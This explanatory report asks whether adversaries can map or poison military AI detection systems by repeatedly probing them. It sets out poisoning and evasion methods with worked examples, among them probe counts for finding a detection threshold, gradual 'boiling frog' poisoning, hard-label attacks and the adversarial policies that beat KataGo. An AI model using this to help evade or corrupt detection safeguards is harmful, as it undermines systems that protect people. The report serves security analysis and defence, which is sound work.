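# Could an adversary train or manipulate a military AI system's decisions by repeatedly probing it?

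## What is the concern, and what would an adversary have to do?

Armed forces use machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, to process more sensor data than people can read. Some of this software is used in decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options for a human who decides. The US military uses the Maven Smart System this way, including for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools. Other software flags unusual activity or rates how threatening an approaching aircraft looks.

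An opponent controls some of the input to a military AI system. An air force, for example, decides where its aircraft fly and can watch how the other side reacts. If it did this often enough, it might work out how the software separates threats from harmless traffic. If the software's owners update it with data from the field, the air force might even change how it does so. "Training the enemy's algorithm" can mean either of these, but changing a system requires several things that learning about it does not.

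### A running example

A hypothetical air-defence aid gives each radar track (the record of one object's position, height and speed over time) a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles an attack. It alerts the crew when *s* exceeds a decision threshold θ, here 0.70. A cruise missile that scores 0.65 triggers no alert, which is a missed detection. A lost private plane that scores 0.75 triggers an alert, which is a false alarm. As long as the scores of hostile and harmless tracks overlap, raising θ reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse.

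Now a neighbouring state sends a drone towards the border, at a height and speed it has chosen, to see what happens. This is probing, which means presenting a system with chosen inputs or behaviour to observe or influence its response. Feedback is whatever the neighbour can observe of that response, such as a radar switching mode, a fighter taking off or an interceptor launching. This is much less informative than the score itself. If a fighter takes off, the neighbour learns that somebody reacted, but not whether the track scored 0.71 or 0.98, or whether the alert came from the aid or from a human lookout.

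### Mapping the aid, moving it, or moving its crew

Even if the aid is a locked model, one whose parameters do not change between approved releases, the neighbour can still work out what it responds to. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute describe how in an article for the Modern War Institute, using imaginary software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. The adversary sends out vehicles of different types and notes which ones draw a response. They write that this takes time and the adversary may lose vehicles, but it eventually learns what the model classifies as a threat and can then predict or avoid its responses. The neighbour could probe the air-defence aid in the same way by flying at 200 metres, then at 150, then at 100, until a flight draws no response.

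How long mapping takes depends on what the adversary already knows. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), the Berkeley computer scientists Barreno, Nelson and colleagues point out that an adversary who doesn't know what kind of decision boundary the system uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space. If the adversary knows the learning algorithm, a few well-chosen probes could be enough. They call this an exploratory attack, their term for any probing used to learn about a system or evade it without changing it.

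An adversary can change the aid itself only if its owners update it. They may retrain it periodically, replacing the model with one trained partly on newly collected data, or use online learning, in which the model changes with each new observation. An adversary who gets data into either kind of update can change later decisions. This is called data poisoning, or a causative attack in the terms of Barreno and colleagues.

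In an invented example, the defenders reset θ each month to the lowest value that no more than 1 per cent of that month's harmless tracks exceed. In an ordinary month they log 10,000 harmless tracks, of which 100 score above 0.70 and 30 above 0.80, so θ stays at 0.70. The neighbour then adds 200 flights that each score exactly 0.80 and turn back. Each one sets off an alert, but no attack follows, so the crew logs the track as harmless. With 10,200 tracks in the log, at most 102 can score above θ. Any θ below 0.80 would leave at least 230 above it, so θ rises to 0.80, and a missile that scores 0.78 no longer causes an alert. The adversary's data share, meaning the fraction of the update's data that it controlled, was about 2 per cent.

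The crew in this example would have seen its false alarms triple in a month, a strong hint that something was going on. A more patient neighbour would build up the flights over a year or two, so that each month looked much like the last. Gradual poisoning, also known as a "boiling frog" attack, proceeds in steps small enough that the defenders accept each one as normal. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that such attacks may be hard to detect. They wrote that an online learner changes by design, which gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change.

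The neighbour can also target the people who tune and use the software. After enough pointless alerts, an officer may raise θ by hand or switch the aid off. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, expects attackers to undermine defenders' trust in a similar way, by inducing systems to label legitimate files as malware. Alternatively, the crew may keep the aid running but stop taking its reports of a certain kind of flight seriously. Repeating a harmless pattern until observers stop treating it as a threat is called conditioning, and it works even on observers without a computer because the update happens in their minds. "Update path" is therefore a useful term for the route by which an observation made during use influences later decisions, whether through a model, a stored memory or a person who changes settings.

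### The taxonomy of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. Their example was an intrusion detection system, software that watches a computer network for break-ins, but the scheme also applies easily to radar tracks.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. A second axis is the type of damage. An integrity attack causes missed detections by making the system classify hostile inputs as normal. An availability attack causes so many missed detections and false alarms that the system becomes effectively unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which presents a later version of the scheme, ties availability attacks mainly to false alarms. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks,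 which focus on one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error will do. A neighbour that wants one type of missile to get past the system is at the targeted end.

Crossing influence with damage gives four cells, which the air-defence aid can fill:

| | Integrity: the aid misses real threats | Availability: errors make the aid useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory: the aid stays as it is** | The neighbour tries out flight profiles with drones and sends its missiles along one that drew no reaction. | The neighbour finds a cheap decoy that scores above 0.70 and launches it by the dozen, so that real tracks drown among false alarms. |
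| **Causative: the aid changes** | The neighbour flies attack-like profiles for months without attacking. The defenders log them as harmless, and the next update raises θ above the score of a real attack. | The neighbour gives its hostile drones the speed and height of airliners. The next update links those features with attack, and the aid starts to alert on civil traffic. |

When people speak of training the enemy's system, they usually mean a causative integrity attack. The 2010 paper gives an example from spam filtering. A spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message with the same words in another order, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned to accept the first message, it passes the spam as well. A flight that turns back at the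 border works the same way, because it matches an attack on every feature that the radar measures. Barreno and colleagues note that the trick is harder when the message is full of words that strongly indicate spam, and that the filter has to retrain on the harmless message before the real campaign begins.

### Five conditions for moving a system

For an adversary to shift a military system's decisions by probing it, the following would have to hold.

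1. *The adversary can cause inputs.* It does not need to break in. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study an attacker who has no "write" permission for the training data and only an "append" permission: he can send new data and cannot touch what is already there. An air force has this permission over a neighbour's radar log simply because it can fly. The difference is the price, as a spammer's bait costs next to nothing and a sortie costs fuel and perhaps the aircraft.
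2. *The defenders record those inputs.* If the radar's software discards its tracks at the end of a shift, no later model can learn from them.
3. *The records influence an update.* The defenders have to use the data, and they have to label it in the way the adversary wants. Barreno and colleagues observe in 2010 that when people label training data carefully by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that an attacker cannot choose the labels. The data share matters here too, since a few dozen flights can vanish in a large log.
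4. *The adversary sees enough of the response to steer.* Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the trained model precisely at every moment, and for a web server this is reasonable, because he can listen in on roughly the same traffic that the model learns from. A foreign air force that watches fighters take off is a long way from that.
5. *The change lasts until the adversary exploits it.* In the invented example the defenders use only the latest month's tracks, so θ drops back to 0.70 a month after the flights stop. A new release, or a suspicious officer, could undo the change sooner.

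Four of these conditions are necessary. Feedback is less essential, because an adversary can poison the model without it, but the adversary then doesn't know whether the change has taken hold and would have to base an attack on a guess. To map a locked model, an adversary only needs to be able to cause inputs and see the responses. Changing the crew's behavior requires inputs, people who remember them, and some freedom for those people to change a setting or ignore an alert. The following sections examine how far real systems meet these conditions.

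### Who has raised the worry

All this was an established research subject in computer security before military writers took it up. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn reported on three workshops that RAND, a US research organisation, held in May and June 2017 with nuclear-security professionals and AI researchers. One group of participants, whom they call "Subversionists", focused on an adversary's ability to trick an AI system. They list four ways to tamper with training data: insiders can replace it, hackers can switch it, someone can plant erroneous samples in openly available data, or an adversary can choose its own behaviour to "set false precedent".

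That last item is causative poisoning through conduct alone, without a break-in. They give it half a sentence and no example, and say more about systems that have finished training. For instance, an adversary might become convinced that it had found a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI adviser would classify as safe even with the missiles on their way. This is an exploratory attack, and it is dangerous whether or not the adversary is right, because the conviction alone might tempt it into a first strike. Such confidence can also be stabilizing, because a state that trusts its ability to fool the enemy's tracking software has less reason to fear for its mobile missile launchers.

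Speakers at a 2019 special operations conference in Arlington were at least as interested in doing this to others' AI systems as in the risk to their own. Breaking Defense's account of the conference, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes mapping, in which an adversary who sees enough of an AI system's inputs and outputs can deduce what the algorithm does in between. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a system's weights should be adjusted constantly, because an adversary will find the weaknesses of a system that stays the same and optimise against them.

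This and the 2006 warning that an adversary can shape a changing system can both be right, depending on where the changes come from. If defenders alter a model on their own schedule, using data the enemy never touched, old probes become less useful and the enemy gains no new way in. The danger arises when the system learns from the enemy's own behaviour. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) describes machines that would learn this way and cautions that some of the samples might be deliberate deception by the enemy.

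Later that year, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) argued in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that systems are vulnerable because operators may know what engineers meant a system to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned, which gives adversaries a reason to attack it to find out. For systems that adapt to their environment, they recommended continuous testing during operation to check that the system has not gone off track, and regular human involvement to keep operators from developing a false sense of security. They do not describe an adversary causing either problem through repeated probing.

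The Modern War Institute article describes a peacetime scenario that comes closer. An adversary suspects that US analysts are collecting images of its armoured vehicles to train recognition software, so it paints a red star on every vehicle that may be under surveillance. The software learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war comes, the adversary removes the stars and may also paint them on civilian vehicles. The scenario meets most of the five conditions, but the adversary never sees how the software responds, so it cannot confirm that the software learned the association.

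Recent statements are mostly about data poisoning in general. A list of failure modes in IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* separates corrupted training data from misleading inputs during operations, such as spoofed sensor readings. This is the same distinction as the one between causative and exploratory attacks. A piece in Homeland Security News Wire argues that militaries make their decision support more exposed when they mix their own intelligence with commercial and open-source data. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), a contributor who was organising a conference on AI and the law of war remarked that none of the abstracts had raised data poisoning, though it might be the "centre of gravity" for AI-enabled operations. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* recommends that the United States use data poisoning against its rivals' systems.

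The military writing explicitly describes the mapping half of the concern, in which an adversary sends out vehicles to see which ones draw a response. The closest it comes to the other half is Geist and Lohn's remark about false precedent, which doesn't specify how often the adversary would have to repeat its behaviour, what it would need to see, or how that behaviour would get into an update. None of these military writers describes the whole sequence, in which an adversary probes a fielded system, watches, adjusts, and so moves the system's threshold towards the attack it is planning. The detailed accounts of that sequence are about spam filters and network traffic.

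## Do fielded military AI systems learn from what an adversary does?

Some do, though usually through people who retrain them. The clearest public case is a US Navy programme that can retrain mine-hunting software on newly collected data in about a week. There is much less public evidence of fielded systems that continually adjust themselves to an enemy, and it comes mostly from research programmes.

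An enemy's behaviour can reach later decisions by several update paths, which differ in speed and in how much approval a change needs. For the hypothetical air-defence aid with its threshold θ of 0.70, they look roughly like this:

| Update path | How the neighbour's flights get in | Delay | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | They don't, until the owners build a new release | Months or years | The authority that accepts new releases |
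| Periodic retraining | Analysts label the radar log, and developers add it to the next training set | Days to months | Developers, testers and whoever accepts the new version |
| Online learning | Each track adjusts the model as it arrives | Seconds to hours | Nobody approves single changes; somebody approved the learning method beforehand |
| Threshold reset by hand | Pointless alerts persuade an officer to raise θ | One shift to several weeks | The officer or a superior |
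| Stored memory or retrieved documents | Someone files a report on the flights, and the software looks it up when a similar track appears | Minutes to days | Often nobody, since filing reports is routine |

A locked model may still have been trained on data shaped by the enemy's actions. Developers may train the next release on everything the radars recorded while the current one was in service. Locking would then only delay the enemy's influence until that release.

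### The Navy's mine-hunters

Unmanned underwater vehicles search for mines with automatic target recognition, software that picks out likely targets in sensor data. A model that works in one sea may fail in another. Latent AI, a Navy contractor, quotes Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. He compared the seabed of the Red Sea with the one off Hawaii, and said the AI also has to adapt to "constantly changing adversary tactics". Updating the models could take up to six months.

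The Navy has been trying to shorten the update cycle since 2022 through Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). At an exercise in autumn 2023, it collected sensor data, trained new models and sent them back to the operators, according to a Navy officer's statement published by Domino Data Lab, another contractor. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an update now took a few days, a cut of 97 per cent. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and getting a model onto the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. Domino sells the software, so its starting figures deserve some caution, but both accounts put the new cycle at about a week.

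The project continued after the exercise. Verdict reported that five vendors were in line for production contracts and that the Navy was extending the infrastructure to other missions. Another $16.5 million followed in April 2025 for developing, deploying and retraining models, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

This shows that the update path exists and is fast, but not that an enemy has ever used it. The Navy presumably decides what lies on the seabed at an exercise, whereas an enemy controls what lies in a strait it has mined. The enemy could first drop a few dozen concrete dummies in the shape of a new mine. If divers found them harmless and analysts labeled the sonar images as clutter, the next model would be less likely to flag that shape when the enemy laid the real mines.

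If updates take six months, the enemy gets two attempts a year to influence the model. If the Navy retrained every six days without a break, the enemy would get about sixty, but the Navy could correct a mistake just as often, provided somebody noticed it. The enemy would also have trouble noticing whether an attempt had worked, because an underwater vehicle that ignores an object reveals very little. And a careful analyst might label the dummies as decoys instead of clutter, which would teach the model to keep flagging them.

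### Ukraine and Maven

Ukrainian developers train recognition software on video that drones record at the front. Russian forces therefore supply much of the training data when they drive, park and camouflage their vehicles in view of the cameras, and they can also add decoys such as inflatable tanks. But the video often shows what happened next, so the people labeling it are more likely to tell a decoy from a tank than a radar crew is to guess correctly why a flight turned back.

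When an analyst rejects a detection in the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting, the rejection might only clear the item from the screen, or it might become a label in the next training set. If the detection was an enemy decoy, it enters a model update only in the second case. Knowing that people use Maven to find targets isn't enough to establish which of these happens, how long a correction takes to reach a model, or whether a second person checks the label.

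### Adapting during a mission

Some fielded systems adapt using decades-old methods that involve no machine learning. Many radars use constant false alarm rate detection, which sets the detection threshold automatically from the noise around each point the radar examines, so that rain and waves don't flood the operator with false alarms. A jammer that raises the noise also raises the threshold, so the radar can miss a weak echo. The threshold drops almost as soon as the jamming stops, so the enemy has to attack while it is jamming and cannot raise the threshold weeks ahead.

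Armed forces have the strongest reason to let a system learn during a mission when it is used for electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radars and radios, because an enemy can change a radar's signals in software between sorties. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to develop such systems through BLADE (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare), for use against radios, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, for use against radars. DARPA wanted the systems to recognise an unfamiliar signal, generate a countermeasure and judge from the enemy's reaction whether it had worked.

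The enemy could fake that reaction. If a radar crew behaves as though a useless jamming signal had blinded it, the jammer may learn to rely on that signal. The crew would have to keep pretending without seeing what the jammer had learned, which is much harder than fooling a spam filter. A research goal does not prove that aircraft in service learn this way, and air forces closely guard how their jammers work.

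The word "adaptive" in a procurement document is also weak evidence that a system learns once fielded. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for proposals from small firms, seeks "adaptive" algorithms because marine life and a varied seabed confuse existing ones in coastal waters. A model that worked over many kinds of seabed could meet that need without changing its parameters at sea.

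### Changes without a new model

An officer can raise the threshold θ by hand in a minute and change the system's decisions as much as a week of retraining would. Crews need some freedom to adjust it, since a setting that works in a quiet winter may be useless in summer, when more light aircraft are flying. But this means that even a heavily tested model can be used with a threshold that someone changed after a bad night.

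Stored records may affect what decision-support software presents even when its model is the same one that testers approved. When a new track resembles an earlier one, the software may look up old reports and show them to the user or pass them to a language model. After thirty reports of flights that turned back at the border, it may present the thirty-first as another such flight.

US policy is making more records available to such tools. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told every component to open up its data catalogues. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI officer must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy also includes a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support.

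### What the rules require after a change

US rules are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved.

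It is unclear how this applies to retraining. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary that preceded the 2023 revision, listed the treatment of retrained models among the issues the department needed to address. The revised text does not specify whether the same network with new parameters counts as a different algorithm. An adversary could exploit that gap by poisoning a model gradually, since no single update would look substantial. But changes are measured against the version that officials approved, so many small ones should eventually add up to a large one, if somebody keeps checking against that version.

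The air-defence aid would not undergo this review. The directive exempts weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles or to software outside a weapon system, which probably excludes the Navy's mine-hunters and much decision-support software.

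For the weapons its rules cover, the Department of Defense requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This requirement is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which the weapon fires at something it should have left alone. A planted change that raises θ would instead make the system engage less often, so it could pass a test designed to catch unintended engagements. Other clauses address the problem more directly. The armed services must design AI in weapons to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing, and must monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. Yet testers must also confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so the department treats fast updating as both a requirement and a risk.

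These provisions may change, or may have changed already, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

British rules cover more systems and deal with updates directly. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to decision-support tools and surveillance recognition software as well as weapons. After an update, testers must check the old behaviours along with the new ones. That would catch a jump in θ from 0.70 to 0.80 if the test set contained an attack that scored between the two. Anyone planning to modify a system must have procedures to keep its behaviour acceptable, and if a system will learn during use, its planners should decide beforehand how to control this. The ministry counts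 operating procedures and data as part of "software", so the rules arguably also cover a threshold written in a crew's manual.

JSP 936 also lists data poisoning as a risk that project teams must analyse, and requires them to record where data came from, from collection until the AI takes it in. Such a record would protect against a hacker who swaps files, but not against the neighbour's flights, because the defenders' own radar recorded them and the data's origin is genuine. The Ministry of Defence concedes that the document is in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the tools needed to comply are still in development.

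Meanwhile, Washington is pushing to field AI faster. The January strategy calls for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud. The Department of War lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and has set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

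Adopting a new commercial model every month doesn't by itself let a hostile air force influence the system, because the vendor hasn't trained the model on anyone's radar logs. The new model might even erase a change that the enemy had spent months planting. The strategy calls for gathering operators' feedback within days and pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This plan is more relevant because the feedback consists partly of operators' reactions to what the enemy did.

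Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also pushed to remove barriers to using counter-drone systems, which are closely related to the air-defence aid. In September 2026 he signed a memo that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvers are to grant interim permission when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay as well. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected version. Whether a retrained drone detector needs another review depends on who decides if the change is material, and a rise in θ from 0.70 to 0.72 probably wouldn't seem material.

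The Pentagon has been stricter about software that AI writes. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and development teams must record the models and significant datasets they used. Retraining can change what a detector ignores without changing its code, so it could easily fall outside such a rule.

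Armed forces keep largely secret how they apply this to particular systems. The US strategy refers to further AI initiatives in classified annexes, and the public edition of JSP 936 replaces references to internal policy with a placeholder. Outsiders generally cannot find out which logs go into which training set, who labels them, or how often a given unit receives a new model. Some of this secrecy helps the defence, since an adversary that doesn't know when the next update is due cannot time its flights around it.

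### Going stale or taking the bait

Locking every model would rule out online learning and delay retraining until the next release, but models lose accuracy as conditions change and adversaries adapt. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into use. If the neighbour buys a missile that flies lower than anything in the aid's training data, the aid may score it at 0.50 and give no alert. Retraining on recent tracks of the neighbour's aircraft and missiles could help, but the neighbour chose how to fly them and may have flown some of them to shape what the radar recorded.

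Faster updating lets the system recognise a new missile sooner, but a planted pattern also takes effect sooner by the same amount, so this dilemma remains.

The exposure is probably worst where little is happening, because the adversary can then supply most of the examples of hostile behaviour. On a quiet border, for example, radars might log 120,000 harmless tracks in a year and 60 approaches by the neighbour's military aircraft. The defenders might add 20 exercise flights in which their own pilots imitate an attack. The neighbour's flights would make up only 0.05 per cent of the log, but 75 per cent (60 of 80) of the examples of hostile behaviour.

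Good practice in machine learning can increase the neighbour's influence on the model. A model that sees 80 hostile tracks among 120,000 harmless ones may learn to label everything harmless, so developers often give rare classes extra weight. The Ministry of Defence notes in JSP 936 that rare classes might need over-representation for this reason. If the developers weight the hostile examples to make up half of the training data, the neighbour's 60 flights account for 37.5 per cent of the total.

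With a share like that, the neighbour can skew the model using only real flights. It can fly every peacetime approach high and fast, so that the model associates hostility with height and speed, and save the low, slow approach for the day of the attack. Defenders can dilute its influence with more exercises, simulated attacks and data from other theatres. The Department of War counts two decades of operational data among America's main advantages, but much of that data comes from campaigns against insurgents, who had no air force to record. Once a war starts, the enemy will still produce most of the hostile examples, but most of its aircraft will be flying real attack missions, so their tracks will show how it attacks.

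## What can an adversary learn by probing a system that does not change?

A locked model gives the same score to the same input, so what an adversary learns about it stays true until the next release. If the system has only one threshold and every probe gets a clear answer, an adversary can find the threshold with seven or eight probes. The number of probes needed grows quickly when the answers are unreliable or the system weighs many features at once.

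### Searching for one threshold

Multiplying the air-defence aid's score by 100 gives a scale from 0 to 100, with θ at 70. The neighbour doesn't know θ. We assume for now that it can fly a drone to produce any score it chooses and can always tell whether the aid has alerted.

The adversary starts in the middle, at 50, and sees no reaction, so θ is at least 50. It then tries 75 and a fighter takes off, so θ is between 50 and 75. Five more flights, at 62.5, 68.75, 71.88, 70.31 and 69.53, narrow the range to between 69.53 and 70.31. Each flight halves the interval, so *n* flights leave a width of 100/2ⁿ, or 0.78 points after seven flights.

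Real feedback is less reliable. A fighter may take off for an exercise, or the crew may ignore an alert. If the neighbour misreads 20 per cent of the responses, its chance of reading all seven correctly is only 21 per cent, and a single mistake can send the search into the wrong half permanently.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each flight and take the majority result. With 13 flights per step, the majority is wrong only if the neighbour misreads at least seven of them, which has a probability of 0.7 per cent. The seven steps then take 7 × 13 = 91 flights, and the total chance of error is just under 5 per cent.

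The neighbour could use fewer flights by keeping a running probability for every possible value of θ and always flying where an alert is about as likely as not. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a minimum number of flights for any such search, which depends on how much information one answer carries. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if it is always right, but only 0.28 bits if it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. For 100 possible positions and a 5 per cent chance that the final result is wrong, the minimum is roughly 23 flights on average, although the formula is exact only for very long searches. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes strategies that come close to this minimum.

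Simple repetition also requires each repeat to be an independent draw, an assumption that *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) states explicitly. If the fighter squadron is grounded for a month, all 13 flights will go unanswered, and the neighbour will be confident of the wrong answer. It can avoid this by spreading the repeats over different weeks and weather, but the search takes longer.

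### What 91 flights would cost and reveal

The search would take more than ten months at two flights a week. That is feasible against a model that stays locked for years, but an officer who adjusts θ by hand halfway through would spoil the search.

In this example, the flights at 75, 71.88 and 70.31 all score above θ, so 39 of the 91 would set off an alert. The neighbour could lose up to 39 drones. It would also give the defenders 91 recordings of how its drones look on radar. Because halving concentrates the flights around the threshold, 52 of them would score within about three points of one another, a pattern an attentive defender might notice.

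The neighbour chooses a drone's height, speed and heading rather than its score, and it learns that drones below, say, 120 metres draw no reaction. It still doesn't know θ, but it may not need θ to plan an attack.

If the neighbour only wants one safe route, it can also stop probing much sooner. Suppose a profile sets off the aid, but the neighbour misses the reaction 20 per cent of the time. The chance of three quiet flights in a row would be only 0.8 per cent, so three quiet flights are good evidence that the profile is safe. But this evidence only applies to a missile that looks the same on radar as the drone did, so a slow drone getting through is little evidence that a fast missile would get through on the same route.

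### From one threshold to many features

A real system would weigh many features together. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) examines how an adversary could probe a classifier, with spam filters as the main example. The adversary starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes. Each change makes an input less useful to the adversary, which wants the most useful input that still gets through and may query the classifier only a reasonable number of times. Lowd and Meek called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Solving it doesn't require learning the whole boundary between flagged and passed inputs.

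They showed that this is feasible against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. If the air-defence aid worked this way, the neighbour could first find a profile right at the boundary by halving, as before. It could then change one feature, such as speed, and measure how much lower it had to fly to get back to the boundary. The ratio of the two changes gives the relative weights of speed and height. With ten features, this takes about ten searches, or around 70 flights with clean feedback and 910 with the 20 per cent error rate and 13 repeats.

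The boundary of a neural network curves, so an exchange rate measured in one place may not hold in another. Researchers have mostly studied how to search such a boundary by trying to fool image classifiers with small changes to a picture. A decision-based or "hard-label" search uses only the label that the classifier returns. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) is an early example. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker first finds a changed image on the far side of the boundary, then adjusts the direction of the change and shrinks it step by step, checking the label each time.

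If the neighbour could see the aid's score fall from 90 to 85, it would know that its changes were working, but a label stays the same until the input crosses the boundary. An attacker who sees only labels therefore has to search close to the boundary, which makes the problem hard, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). The paper compares its method with 13 others and reports that it needs fewer queries.

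Even so, current attacks need a large number of queries for anyone who has to make a flight for each one. The 2026 work on low-cost attacks treats fewer than 100 queries as a limited budget, within which a search that starts in a poor direction is hard to correct. Those queries are digital, cost almost nothing and always return the classifier's true answer. The neighbour needed about as many flights to find a single threshold.

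An attacker can save queries by using surrogate models, which are similar classifiers that it fully controls. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates to estimate a search direction and queries to the real target to correct it. The neighbour could build a surrogate of the air-defence aid by tracking its own aircraft with its own radars. It would then fly mainly to check the surrogate's predictions.

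### Copying the whole model

In model extraction, the adversary tries to copy the target, usually by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training a new model to give the same ones. The neighbour would record each flight's height, speed and heading, and whether it drew a reaction. A copy trained on 91 such records, about a fifth of them wrong, would be crude, but the neighbour could test thousands of routes on it without flying them.

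Cryptographers have the more ambitious aim of working out a network's actual parameters. Carlini and colleagues showed at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference that this is possible from labels alone in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds in general. The method depends on observing each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, as it switches between active and inactive. Some neurons are almost always active, and a single one of these can stop the attack. Observing such a neuron switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The same paper proposes recovering the missing parameters from later layers instead, and research was continuing in September 2026 with *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction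 Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

A foreign air force could not practically extract a model this way. A polynomial number of queries can still be millions, and the attacker has to set each input very precisely to catch a neuron switching. Wind alone would move a drone by more than the allowable error. Extraction matters more where the adversary can query the software directly, for example when the military system uses a commercial model that anyone can buy access to.

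### Rehearsing against a frozen opponent: Go

An adversary that has a copy of the system can practise against it as often as it likes. The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

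KataGo plays better the more future positions it searches before each move. With 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Go programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves, and KataGo's games had evidently not taught it to judge such rings.

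Training the adversary took about a million games and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. No air force can fly a million sorties, and a neighbour watching for fighters would see far less of the air-defence aid's output than the adversary saw of KataGo's. To repeat the experiment, the neighbour would need a working copy of the aid, perhaps stolen, captured or bought from the same manufacturer.

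Once the weakness is known, though, an expert player can exploit it without computer help. One member of the team, himself an expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He also beat Leela Zero, a different program. The adversary itself won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The human understood the trick and could adapt it, whereas the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies.

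KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

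| Program attacked | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
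| KataGo, May 2024, more again | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
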